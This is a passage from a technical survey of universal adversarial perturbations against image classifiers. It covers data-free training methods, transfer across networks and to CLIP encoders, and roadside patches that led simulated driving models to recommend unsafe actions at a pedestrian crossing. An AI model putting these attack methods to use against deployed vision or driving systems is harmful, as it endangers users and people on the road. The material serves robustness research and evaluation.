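A simple argument explains why a universal pattern $v$ should still work when shifted. Let $T$ shift an image ten pixels to the right. A shifted photograph is still an ordinary photograph, so $v$ should work on $T(x)$ as well as on $x$. Shifting the perturbed image $T(x)+v$ back to the left gives $x + T^{-1}(v)$, the original photograph with a shifted pattern. If the network gives roughly the same output for an image and its shifted copy, the shifted pattern must work too. The tolerance thus follows from universality and from how these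 networks treat shifts, and it needn't mean that the network recognizes birds as people do.

It also casts doubt on the claim by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that their patterns for GoogLeNet were diverse because the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. A finely textured pattern and a shifted copy of it can also be nearly at right angles, although they contain the same features. Park and colleagues also question whether such angles are a good measure of similarity. They think different universal perturbations probably have much the same content, because they found so little useful signal in them in their own experiments.

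### Training on perturbations alone

Some features that a network uses are faint enough for a small perturbation to reverse, yet still help to predict the correct class of ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues called them non-robust features, and in 2019 they devised an experiment to show that per-image perturbations contain them. Park and colleagues repeated it with both kinds of perturbation:

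1. Take a training photograph and pick a new label at random, say "bird" for a photograph of a truck.
2. Add a perturbation that makes an already trained network output "bird".
3. Store the perturbed photograph with the label "bird".
4. Train a new network from scratch on a large set of such photographs.
5. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The training labels look wrong to a person, because only the perturbation connects the truck to "bird". If the new network still recognises real birds, the perturbations must contain something that real birds have.

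With per-image perturbations, the new network classified 74.5% of real test photographs correctly. With universal ones, it classified 23.2% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The gap was also large under a maximum-norm limit (78.7% and 26.5%) and on CIFAR-10 (64.3% and 23.3%). Universal perturbations still gave 19.1% in a stricter version, designed so that the photographs' robust features pointed away from the correct answer, which suggests that they contain some useful signal, but not much.

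Park and colleagues also varied the number of images that each perturbation had to serve:

| Images per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real photographs (%) | 74.5 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 |

The useful signal has mostly gone by 16 or 32 images, but recognisable shapes appear only at around 64. Sharing one size limit between two images doesn't fully explain the loss, because per-image perturbations at half the limit gave 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for pairs. The variety of the images isn't the main cause either, since perturbations that had to work on a single original ImageNet class, such as one breed of dog, gave only 27.1%.

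### Two meanings of "feature"

Zhang and colleagues and Park and colleagues use the word "feature" differently, which is why their results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues count anything to which the trained network responds, and they find that universal perturbations contain strong features. Park and colleagues also require a feature to predict the true class of real photographs, and they find that universal perturbations contain much weaker features than per-image perturbations do.

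A pattern can easily predict the labels of training images without teaching a network much about real ones. Suppose every training image labelled "bird" contains the same faint bird head. A new network can reach a low training loss by detecting that one drawing, without learning about wings, beaks or any other kind of bird. Per-image perturbations differ from one photograph to the next, so the network has to learn many weak cues, which together carry a lot of information about real birds.

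On this reading, the 23.2% reflects a lack of both variety and useful content. Park and colleagues tried using more distinct universal patterns, which helped only marginally. That test is inconclusive because the patterns for a given class all looked alike, even when the loss rewarded differences.

The recognisable shapes don't make the patterns robust, either. Park and colleagues amplified a universal pattern computed on the ordinary network, but an adversarially trained network didn't respond to it at any strength they tried. Unlike a network trained to ignore small changes, the ordinary network seems to classify even a very faint bird head as a bird.

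### Features and the decision boundary

Zhang and colleagues present their account as one that doesn't rely on the curvature of the decision boundary, but it is compatible with the geometric account and overlaps with it a good deal. The normal to the boundary between class $k$ and a dominant class $t$ points along $\nabla f_t - \nabla f_k$. If one pattern raises the logit $f_t$ near almost every image, the normals near those images must partly align, so strong features for class $t$ and shared normals describe the same fact. The feature account also specifies which class the perturbed images move toward.

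Vadillo and colleagues measured this overlap in their speech network. They collected DeepFool perturbations for many clips, expressed them as changes to a compact summary of the sound's spectrum, and computed the singular vectors, as the 2016 study had done for images. They then used each of the first 50 singular vectors as a perturbation. For 84% of these vectors, more than half of the misclassified clips went to "left" or "unknown", compared with 32% for singular vectors from random perturbations. The directions that the boundaries share therefore largely lead to the dominant labels. In the raw sound wave, however, the DeepFool perturbations showed no more shared structure than random ones, so the result depends on how the sound is represented.

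Reversing a pattern's sign could help distinguish the curvature account from the feature account. On the curvature account, subtracting a pattern should fool the network about as well as adding it. This doesn't follow from the feature account, because the negative of a sea lion pattern needn't look like a sea lion. Jetley and colleagues' diamond stripes worked with either sign, but this doesn't show which account is right, because a feature detector that ignores the direction of contrast would give the same result.

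The feature view has been useful for building attacks. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) compared loss functions under identical training conditions. For untargeted attacks, the loss with the highest overall fooling rate was one that turns the whole logit vector away from its original direction, instead of only lowering the correct class's logit. The feature view remains incomplete as an explanation, however. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) notes that several explanations for universal perturbations existed by then, but that it was less clear how to account for their universality together with the other known properties of adversarial perturbations, including how common they are.

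## Substitute images and noise in place of training data, 2020 to 2026

The study of logit correlations suggested that images act mostly as noise to a universal perturbation. If so, an attacker should be able to train one on almost any varied set of pictures. Mopuri and colleagues, however, had concluded in 2018 that a method that aims directly at changing labels needs images from the distribution it attacks, because the 2016 algorithm did so badly with scene photographs. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with gradient training, and most of the drop in performance disappeared.

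### Photographs from other collections

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) trained targeted perturbations on ImageNet and on three sets of proxy data. COCO and Pascal VOC are photograph collections for object detection, and Places365 contains scenes. They trained each pattern for 1,000 steps on batches of 32 images, with the usual perturbation limit of 10, and repeated this for eight target classes, including "sea lion", "fig" and "combination lock". *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* gives the averages on ImageNet validation images. Each cell below shows the fooling rate, then the targeted fooling rate, both in per cent.

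| Network | ImageNet | COCO | Pascal VOC | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.9 / 48.6 | 89.9 / 47.2 | 88.9 / 46.9 | 90.0 / 42.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 77.7 / 59.9 | 76.8 / 59.8 | 76.7 / 58.9 | 76.4 / 60.0 |
| VGG-16 | 92.5 / 75.0 | 92.2 / 75.1 | 92.2 / 74.7 | 92.1 / 73.4 |
| VGG-19 | 91.6 / 71.6 | 91.6 / 68.8 | 90.5 / 68.8 | 91.5 / 64.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.8 / 66.3 | 79.9 / 65.7 | 79.1 / 65.2 | 78.0 / 62.5 |

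Switching to proxy data lowers the fooling rate by at most 2.8 points. The targeted rates vary more, but the largest gap, on VGG-19 with Places365, comes mostly from the target "fig", whose rate falls from 74.4% to 24.3%. Without "fig", the averages would be 71.2% and 70.3%. On GoogLeNet, scene photographs now give a fooling rate of 76.4%, compared with 28.2% for the 2016 algorithm, so the algorithm must have been the main cause of the earlier failure.

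The choice of image collection matters when few images are used. With ten training images for VGG-16, ImageNet photographs gave a targeted fooling rate of 66.0% and Places365 photographs gave 0.7%. With 100 images the rates were 78.7% and 53.1%, and with 1,000 they were almost equal.

Not every background works. On VGG-19, training on plain white images gave a fooling rate of 37.0% and Gaussian noise gave 33.5%, and almost no images were classified as the target class. The network labelled the white-image pattern "sea lion" when it received the pattern alone, but the training images had contained no competing features, and the pattern failed when added to photographs. The network labelled the noise-trained pattern "zebra", possibly because of its stripes.

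Some photographs also consistently resist universal perturbations. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues computed five patterns for VGG-16, each of which failed to change the labels of between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 validation images. Any two patterns shared at least 1,028 of these images, whereas fewer than 40 would be expected by chance. The resistant images tend to contain repeated patterns and strong edges, which fits the finding that universal perturbations work mainly through high frequencies.

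### Cosine-UAP and jigsaw patterns

The untargeted loss of 2020 needed the correct ImageNet label of each training image, and pictures from elsewhere don't come with one. The 2021 method, Cosine-UAP, needs no labels. It minimises the cosine similarity between the logits before and after the attacker adds the pattern:

$$L(v) = \frac{f(x)^\top f(x+v)}{\|f(x)\|_2\,\|f(x+v)\|_2}.$$

In the made-up classifier used earlier to explain logit correlation, the logits were (10, 6, 2, 2) for the image and (7, 3, 0, 10) for the sum. Their cosine similarity is 0.72, whereas unchanged logits would give 1. Lowering the similarity turns the logit vector away from its original direction, and at some point another class usually gets the highest logit.

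With ImageNet photographs, this fooled VGG-16 on 97.4% of images and ResNet-152 on 90.2%, after about a minute of computation. Zhang and colleagues also tried making the perturbed image's logits resemble those of the pattern alone. This worked less well, at 94.6% and 80.2%, although it seems a natural approach if the pattern is supposed to dominate.

With random crops, flips and small rotations to add variety, just 64 photographs gave a fooling rate of 96.0% on VGG-16, and 32 gave 93.5%. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack Supplementary Material*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) trained on photographs of only one kind of object, quilts, and still reached 91.8% on VGG-16, although the rate on ResNet-152 fell to 77.6%.

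They then replaced photographs entirely with artificial "jigsaw" images, which imitate photographs' smoothness over short distances and detail at several scales. Each image is a patchwork of regions, and its frequency sets how fine the patchwork is. The table shows fooling rates, in per cent, for Cosine-UAP with different artificial images. The average also includes AlexNet and VGG-19.

| Training images | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | Average of five networks |
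|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 72.3 | 40.3 | 47.2 | 61.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 76.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 67.9 |
| Flat images | 81.3 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 62.1 |
| Jigsaw, fixed frequency | 85.6 | 78.6 | 62.9 | 79.4 |
| Jigsaw, variable frequency | 89.5 | 87.6 | 65.4 | 84.1 |

The best average is slightly above the 82.5% that the 2016 algorithm reached with 10,000 real photographs. The exception is ResNet-152, where the same loss does about 25 points better with real photographs.

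How well a pattern works also depends on the input size. A pattern that fooled VGG-16 on 89.5% of images at 224 pixels a side fooled it on only 54% to 65% at four other sizes. Resizing the pattern at random during training raised those rates to between 62% and 72% but lowered the rate at the original size by about three points.

### AT-UAP and TRM-UAP

In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (2022), Li, Yang and colleagues train the data-free form of AT-UAP on images that a network recognises but a person would not. They start from a plain grey image with faint noise, pick a label at random and take ten gradient steps that make the network recognise that label. They then train the universal pattern to lower the label's logit. The idea resembles the class impressions of 2018, but these images take much less computation to make. A second loss term rewards similar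 logits across the batch, which raised the average fooling rate over five networks from 86.7% to 87.95%.

The ten steps account for nearly all of the improvement. On VGG-16, the full method reached 94.5%, compared with 51.1% for grey images alone and 30.6% for Gaussian noise.

TRM-UAP, by Liu and colleagues, goes back to the activation-raising losses of 2017 to 2019 and adds a term for the negative values that a convolutional layer passes to its ReLU. If $C_i^+$ and $C_i^-$ are the positive and negative outputs of layer $i$, the method maximises

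$$\sum_{i=1}^{l'} \log\|C_i^+(x+v)\|_2 \;-\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{l''} \log\|C_i^-(x+v)\|_2.$$

A loss that rewards only positive outputs gives no gradient for an output of −0.1, because the ReLU blocks it. The second term pushes such values up towards zero, and the first term can then further raise those that become positive. Adding the second term raised fooling rates by roughly 8 to 18 points for patterns computed on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

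The limits $l'$ and $l''$ restrict the sums to shallow layers and can differ. On ResNet-152, the sum over negative outputs stops after the first 20% of convolutional layers, earlier than the sum over positive outputs. The training images are noise and jigsaws, and they get harder over time because Liu and colleagues expected training to be difficult if complex images came first. *Supplementary Material for TRM-UAP* (2023) explains that the standard deviation of the noise and the frequency of the jigsaws rise in steps.

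*Texture Re-scalable* (2024) takes a simpler approach, repeating a small-scale pattern across the image, much like the tiles for segmentation networks. This improved four existing methods, with and without training data, in tests on eight convolutional networks.

### PSP-UAP

Lee and colleagues noticed that even an unfinished universal perturbation contains varied image content. One pattern for DenseNet-121 received the label "safe" as a whole, but crops from it received labels such as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their 2025 method, PSP-UAP, therefore takes its training images from the pattern while still optimizing it. PSP stands for "pseudo-semantic prior", their name for the pattern combined with noise.

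Each round works like this:

1. Draw random noise $z$ and add the current pattern to it.
2. Crop ten random regions from the result and enlarge each to full size. These are the training images $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$.
3. Add the current pattern $v$ to each of them, as in a real attack.
4. Apply a random transformation $T$, which rotates the picture by up to 6 degrees, rescales it by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or shuffles its four quarters.
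5. Give each image a weight that is larger the less $v$ changes the network's output.
6. Take a gradient step on the loss, clip $v$ to ±10 and rescale it if it has saturated, as in GD-UAP.

An enlarged crop contains coarse fragments of the pattern, so the attacker is in effect training $v$ to disrupt magnified pieces of itself.

The weight is

$$w_n = \frac{1}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_n \,\|\, Q_n)},$$

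where $P_n$ and $Q_n$ are the class probabilities for $T(x_n)$ and $T(x_n+v)$, computed from logits divided by a constant called the temperature. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. An image with a divergence of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with a divergence of 4 gets 0.25, so the image that resists the pattern counts eight times as much.

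The full loss is

$$L(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log\Big(w_n\,\big\|\ell_i\big(T(x_n+v)\big)\big\|_2\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the activation of layer $i$, and $N$ is 10.

Taken literally, this formula doesn't give the weights their intended effect. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so $\log w_n$ becomes a separate term. If the software treats $w_n$ as a constant, the weight has no effect on the gradient. If the gradient passes through $w_n$, lowering the loss favours large weights, which correspond to small changes in the network's output, the opposite of what an attack needs. The weight would have to multiply the logarithm instead. Lee and colleagues found that weighting helps, so their code probably differs from the printed formula.

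In an ablation with patterns computed on ResNet-152, they added the components one at a time. Crops of the pattern beat random noise as training images, weights and transformations each improved the result further, and the combination worked best. Transformations made things worse when the training images were pure noise, presumably because noise has nothing in it that is useful to rotate or shuffle. The same additions improved GD-UAP and TRM-UAP. Crops helped less on AlexNet, and transformations helped transfer to other networks more than they helped white-box attacks.

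The table compares white-box fooling rates on ImageNet validation images, in per cent, with a limit of 10.

| Network | Cosine-UAP, jigsaws | AT-UAP, data-free | TRM-UAP | PSP-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.07 | 96.66 | 93.53 | 91.77 |
| VGG-16 | 89.48 | 94.50 | 94.30 | 96.26 |
| VGG-19 | 86.81 | 92.85 | 91.35 | 94.65 |
| ResNet-152 | 65.35 | 73.15 | 67.46 | 85.65 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.57 | 82.60 | 85.32 | 81.43 |
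| Average | 84.06 | 87.95 | 86.39 | 89.95 |

PSP-UAP's lead comes entirely from ResNet-152. Its fooling rate on the other four networks averages 91.0%, slightly behind TRM-UAP at 91.1% and AT-UAP at 91.7%. But data-free methods had always done worst on ResNet-152, so improvement was most needed there. PSP-UAP's rate on that network is slightly above the 83.9% that Zhang, Xu and colleagues reached in the same year with 500 real training images. Stochastic gradient aggregation fools ResNet-152 on 94.0% of images when it uses the full training data.

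### Hidden uses of data

"Data-free" usually means that no real image enters the loss. Real images can still influence the result if researchers use them to choose settings or decide when to stop.

Liu and colleagues use different layer limits and a different α for each network, and periodically test the pattern on a "surrogate dataset" that they don't identify. Lee and colleagues chose the transformation ranges and the number of crops using 1,000 ImageNet training images. They stop training after a set number of fooling-rate tests without a new best result, but don't say which images they use for those tests. Cosine-UAP and the data-free AT-UAP run for a fixed number of steps, so they don't need such tests, but their designers could also see which artificial images worked best on ImageNet.

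PSP-UAP uses a separate temperature for each network, but this tuning hardly matters, since its average would still be 89.5% with a temperature of 4 for all of them. Other settings can matter more. In Lee and colleagues' tests, TRM-UAP fooled MobileNet-v3 on 79.7% of images with a limit of 8 but only 73.1% with a limit of 10. The larger limit allows every pattern that the smaller one does, so the drop must come from the settings or the optimisation.

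An attacker without ImageNet could do the same tuning on other photographs, because measuring a fooling rate requires no correct labels. But the attacker could also train on those photographs. The targeted patterns that Zhang and colleagues trained on COCO in 2020 had an average fooling rate of 86.1% over the same five networks, almost equal to TRM-UAP's 86.4%, even though they also had to push images towards a chosen class. A strict ban on data is therefore mostly unnecessary for ordinary photographs. It makes more sense for secret or specialised data, such as medical scans, for which similar images may be hard to get. Results on ImageNet can't establish whether jigsaws or crops of a pattern would work on such data.

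Architecture is a more serious limit. PSP-UAP fooled ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, on 86.6% of images, but it largely failed on the transformer DeiT3. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a loss designed for convolutional networks. Their explanation is plausible because *FG-UAP*, which trains on photographs with a different loss, fooled three vision transformers on most images. Universal perturbations can therefore fool transformers, but raising activations without any images seems to be a poor way to find them.

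## Transfer to networks the attacker has not seen

Most of the fooling rates so far were measured on the same network the attacker used to compute the pattern. The curved subspaces of different networks partly overlap, which gives some reason to expect the pattern to fool other networks too. Its success rate on them depends on the pair of networks, and even more on what counts as success.

### The 2016 cross-network table

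Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their six universal perturbations on all six networks, with the maximum-norm limit of 10. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent. Each row is for the network on which they computed the perturbation (the surrogate), and each column except the last is for the network on which they tested it. The last column averages the rates on the five networks other than the surrogate.

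| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 47.4 | 50.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 | 42.9 |
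| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 84.0 | 47.1 |

The perturbation from VGG-19 fooled every other network on at least 53.6% of images, while the one from GoogLeNet fooled them on 39.2% to 46.2%. Random noise with the same size limit changes roughly one label in ten, so even the lowest of these rates is about four times as high.

Transfer is strongest between networks with similar designs. For example, VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ only in depth, and VGG-F, despite its name, is a shallow network much like CaffeNet. Similarity doesn't fully explain transfer, though, because the rate between the same two networks can depend on the direction. The perturbation computed for VGG-16 fools VGG-F on 63.4% of images, but the one computed for VGG-F fools VGG-16 on only 42.1%.

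The fooling rate on the surrogate is also a poor predictor of transfer. VGG-F has the highest fooling rate on its own perturbation. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have the lowest on theirs, yet their perturbations transfer best. An attacker who chose VGG-F as the surrogate for its 93.7% fooling rate would average 12 percentage points less on unseen networks than one who chose VGG-16.

The 2016 paper calls the perturbations "doubly universal" because they work across both images and networks. Its discussion of the table adds "to some extent", which is fairer because the average fooling rate is 84% on the surrogate but 52% on other networks.

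### Chosen labels rarely carry over

A fooling rate counts any change of label. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues tested whether a pattern that makes one network label images "sea lion" has the same effect on another network. They computed the patterns on COCO photographs. Each cell shows the fooling rate, then the targeted fooling rate, as percentages.

| Computed on | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
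|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.5 / 49.6 | 54.8 / 0.01 | 60.4 / 0.13 | 58.7 / 0.09 | 47.0 / 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 53.3 / 0.02 | 75.5 / 62.1 | 50.5 / 0.17 | 48.8 / 0.14 | 34.9 / 0.34 |
| VGG-16 | 53.7 / 0.03 | 41.3 / 0.02 | 93.6 / 82.9 | 83.0 / 13.7 | 36.7 / 0.01 |
| VGG-19 | 53.7 / 0.02 | 39.8 / 0.02 | 83.4 / 44.5 | 92.5 / 75.6 | 35.4 / 0.01 |
| ResNet-152 | 54.5 / 0.03 | 42.4 / 0.07 | 55.1 / 1.63 | 55.1 / 1.05 | 80.5 / 70.2 |

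The patterns change between a third and 60% of labels on networks from other families, but almost never to "sea lion". The highest targeted rate between families is 1.63%, from ResNet-152 to VGG-16. Twelve of the eighteen rates are below 0.1%, the share of validation photographs that show sea lions. At a rate of 0.01%, the network labels only five of the 50,000 photographs "sea lion", although 50 of them show one. Where the rate is below 0.1%, the pattern apparently stops the network from recognizing real sea lions instead of making it label other photographs "sea lion".

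Within the VGG family, the chosen label does transfer, but unevenly. VGG-19's pattern makes VGG-16 predict that label on 44.5% of images, while VGG-16's pattern does the same to VGG-19 on only 13.7%, although the two fooling rates are almost the same. Zhang and colleagues note that targeted per-image perturbations had already shown the same divide between families.

They also report how strongly the responses of two networks correlate for each pattern. The correlation is about 0.5 between the two VGG networks and at most 0.36 for any other pair. It predicts the targeted rate only roughly. The correlation is 0.36 both from VGG-16 to AlexNet and from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, but the targeted rate is 0.03% for the first pair and 1.63% for the second.

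Features that push a surrogate strongly toward the class "sea lion" mostly just disrupt an unrelated network, so the attacker can expect that network to make errors but can't choose which ones.

### Universal and per-image perturbations compared

Neither table includes per-image perturbations, so the tables don't show whether universality helps or hurts transfer. Park and colleagues compared universal and per-image perturbations directly, using projected gradient descent and the same Euclidean limit for both, equivalent to about 1,530 on the 0 to 255 scale. They computed targeted perturbations on a ResNet-18 with ten broad ImageNet classes, then tested the perturbations on a second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, and on a VGG-16.

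The comparison included only perturbed images that had fooled the surrogate network, and it excluded images that had the target label to begin with. Per-image perturbations transferred better to both other networks for all ten target classes. The counting rule, if anything, helps the universal patterns, because it drops the harder images on which they failed to fool the surrogate. The per-image attack fooled the surrogate on every image, so it gets no such benefit.

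Park and colleagues read this as further evidence that universal perturbations contain less of the faint signal that independently trained networks share. That fits their finding that a network trained on universal perturbations learns little about real photographs.

Park and colleagues found that a universal pattern reaches a chosen class on another network less often than a perturbation tailored to the image. This is consistent with the phrase "doubly universal", because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether a single pattern still changes many labels on another network, and found that it does. An attacker might still prefer the universal pattern because it needs no computation for each picture, but shouldn't expect it to transfer better.

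The choice of surrogate matters here too. The adversarially trained network, which the ordinary network's pattern did not fool, was a good surrogate. Park and colleagues computed a pattern on it at five times the usual size, and that pattern fooled the ordinary network even after they scaled it down.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

A method that fools the surrogate more often doesn't always transfer better to other networks. In 2025 Lee and colleagues compared PSP-UAP, which uses crops of the pattern instead of photographs, with stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA) and the data-based form of AT-UAP, which both use ImageNet images. Their published averages include the surrogate, so the table shows the fooling rate on the surrogate separately from the average on the other four networks, in per cent.

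| Surrogate | SGA, surrogate | SGA, others | AT-UAP, surrogate | AT-UAP, others | PSP-UAP, surrogate | PSP-UAP, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.4 | 53.2 | 97.0 | 50.2 | 91.8 | 66.5 |
| VGG-16 | 98.4 | 62.0 | 97.5 | 59.5 | 96.3 | 70.5 |
| VGG-19 | 97.7 | 63.5 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 94.7 | 67.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 94.0 | 69.1 | 91.5 | 67.3 | 85.7 | 77.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 92.1 | 71.8 | 90.8 | 66.3 | 81.4 | 70.1 |

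PSP-UAP fools every surrogate less often than either data-based method does, but on unseen networks it has a higher average fooling rate than both for four of the five surrogates. The exception is GoogLeNet, where SGA has the higher average whether or not the surrogate itself is included. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, PSP-UAP beats both methods on each of the four unseen networks, and it leads SGA by 12 points on GoogLeNet.

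The comparison doesn't show that real photographs make a pattern overfit to the surrogate, because PSP-UAP also uses a different loss and transforms its training images. The transformations help transfer but can slightly lower the rate on the surrogate, which is the same trade-off seen in the table. Lee and colleagues didn't apply them to SGA.

AT-UAP allows a cleaner comparison because it has both a data-based and a data-free form. Averaged over the five surrogates, the data-based form reaches 94.9% on the surrogate and 60.4% on the other networks, while the data-free form reaches 88.0% and 59.3%. The photographs therefore add about seven points on the surrogate and about one elsewhere. Most of their benefit seems specific to the surrogate, but they do not hurt transfer. A data-free method does not necessarily transfer well either, since TRM-UAP averages 60.0% on unseen networks, below the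 63.9% of the data-based SGA.

Comparing the 2016 table with SGA's results also suggests that, for some surrogates, a higher fooling rate on the surrogate itself does not bring better transfer. Patterns computed on VGG-16 fooled that network at a rate of 78.3% with the 2016 algorithm and 98.4% with SGA. Their rate on GoogLeNet barely changed, from 56.5% to 55.8%, and on ResNet-152 it fell from 63.4% to 49.0%. But the rate on VGG-16 for patterns computed on GoogLeNet rose from 39.2% to 83.6%. The two studies may have used different weights, so results for any single pair of networks are hard to interpret.

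In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found that per-image perturbations reached 100% success on the surrogates almost immediately, while their success on the target often kept rising for many more steps. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps even though the loss on the surrogate kept increasing. The attacker therefore cannot rely on either surrogate measure to decide when to stop. Universal methods that stop when the surrogate's fooling rate levels off may have the same weakness.

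### Old networks as the test bed

The five networks in these comparisons date from 2012 to 2015, and two of them, VGG-16 and VGG-19, are nearly the same. PSP-UAP's patterns transfer between these two at over 92%. Without VGG-19, the average transfer rate for patterns from VGG-16 drops from 70.5% to 63.1%.

The older networks also seem easier to fool. Lee and colleagues computed patterns on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3 and Inception-v3. On average, these patterns fooled the usual five older networks on 65.9% of images, but a pattern computed on one of the four networks fooled the other three on only 56.1%.

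Their test with DeiT3, a vision transformer from 2022, is more worrying. With DeiT3 as the surrogate, the PSP-UAP pattern fooled DeiT3 itself on only 9.5% of images, about as often as noise fools an older network. Yet it fooled the usual five networks on 43.1%, a higher rate than several entries in the 2016 table. A rate of around 40% on these networks is therefore weak evidence that they share a vulnerability with the surrogate. Noise is too easy a baseline, because regular structure alone can do much more damage, as the plain checkerboard did. A fairer baseline would be a structured pattern not optimised on any network.

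Fooling rates also depend heavily on the size limit. Patterns from ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3 and Inception-v3 on an average of 44.6% of images with a limit of 8, 59.6% with 10 and 85.0% with 16. The same method will therefore show much better transfer in a paper that uses a limit of 12 or 16 than in one that uses 10.

Suya and colleagues argue that most evaluations are too easy. Untargeted attacks on ordinary networks often succeed so frequently that the results don't distinguish good methods from bad ones, and testing targeted attacks or adversarially trained targets would be more informative. They also note that the surrogate and target usually share the same training data. Attackers in practice are more likely to have plenty of roughly similar data, a setting for which the survey found no attacks. The universal perturbation tables also have the flaw of shared training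 data, because all their networks learned the same thousand classes from ImageNet.

### Vision transformers

The little evidence available suggests that patterns transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers. Lee and colleagues' pattern from ConvNeXt-B, a 2022 convolutional network, fooled the usual five networks on 59.5% of images, but fooled DeiT3, a transformer, on only 13.9%. With TRM-UAP, the rate on DeiT3 was 10.1%.

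Lee and colleagues think this limitation also applies to data-based methods. Their figures for DeiT3 cover only two data-free methods, so the general claim needs more support.

### One pattern for many CLIP encoders

CLIP is a method for training an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors, called embeddings. The image encoders matter to attackers because many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use them to process the picture. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a single pattern that works on many of these encoders and the models built from them.

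Their untargeted attack makes the embedding of the perturbed image as different as possible from the original embedding:

$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_x \cos\big(f(x+v),\, f(x)\big).$$

This is Cosine-UAP's loss with embeddings in place of logits. Averaging it over several encoders $f$ works even if their embeddings have different lengths, because each encoder contributes only one number.

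Using every available encoder at every step would be slow. The method instead keeps a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders and picks a quarter of them at each step, by the score

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}.$$

$R_i$ is a running average of the loss on encoder $i$, which is high if the pattern doesn't yet fool it. The method has picked that encoder $n_i$ times, out of $n$ picks in total. Suppose $n$ is 100. An encoder with an average loss of 0.9 and 40 picks scores 0.9 + 0.48 = 1.38. Another with an average loss of 0.5 but only 5 picks scores 0.5 + 1.36 = 1.86, so the method picks it next. If both had the same number of picks, the method would choose the one with the higher average loss.

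With a limit of 12, the resulting patterns transferred to encoders outside the pool and to vision-language models. They disrupted classification, image search, captioning and question answering more effectively than GD-UAP, TRM-UAP and several attacks designed for CLIP. Transfer improved as the pool grew, and the rule for picking encoders mattered less than the pool's size. A larger pool is also more likely to contain an encoder similar to the target, so the improvement does not necessarily mean that the patterns would work on an encoder unlike those in the pool.

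Huang and colleagues also report transfer for targeted patterns, which pull the image embedding towards a text the attacker chooses. This goes beyond the 2020 result for "sea lion". One likely reason is that they train each pattern on many encoders at once. Another is that CLIP encoders all learn to match pictures with captions, so the visual features they link to a given text may vary less between encoders than the features for a given class vary between ImageNet classifiers.

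### Roadside patches for driving models

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested three models that take images from a car's camera and recommend an action in words. Their attack places visible patches on a bus shelter or billboard in a driving simulator, so the results aren't comparable with those for faint patterns. They optimised each patch with about 6,000 queries to one model, then tried it on the other two. The table gives the percentage of video frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action at a pedestrian crossing.

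| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

On a simulated highway, the transferred patches succeeded on 61.7% to 74.3% of frames. These rates are high for an attacker who doesn't know which model a car uses, but each comes from only five runs of 8 to 12 frames. The baseline runs had no patch, rather than an ordinary advertisement in the same place, so some of the effect may come from any eye-catching picture. A patch optimised for all three models at once did slightly worse on each of them than the best patch transferred from another model, which also suggests that the patches may not depend much on the model.

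Fernandez and colleagues attribute transfer mainly to shared CLIP-style image encoders, and say that Dolphins and LeapVAD therefore transfer best to each other. But in their results, the two highest transfer success rates, at the crossing and on the highway, are between LeapVAD and OmniDrive. They rank transfer by the ratio of transferred to original success, and two of the reported ratios don't match their formula. For the patch transferred from LeapVAD to OmniDrive, 72.1 divided by 71.7 is 1.01, but the paper gives 0.85.

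### Jailbreak images that don't transfer

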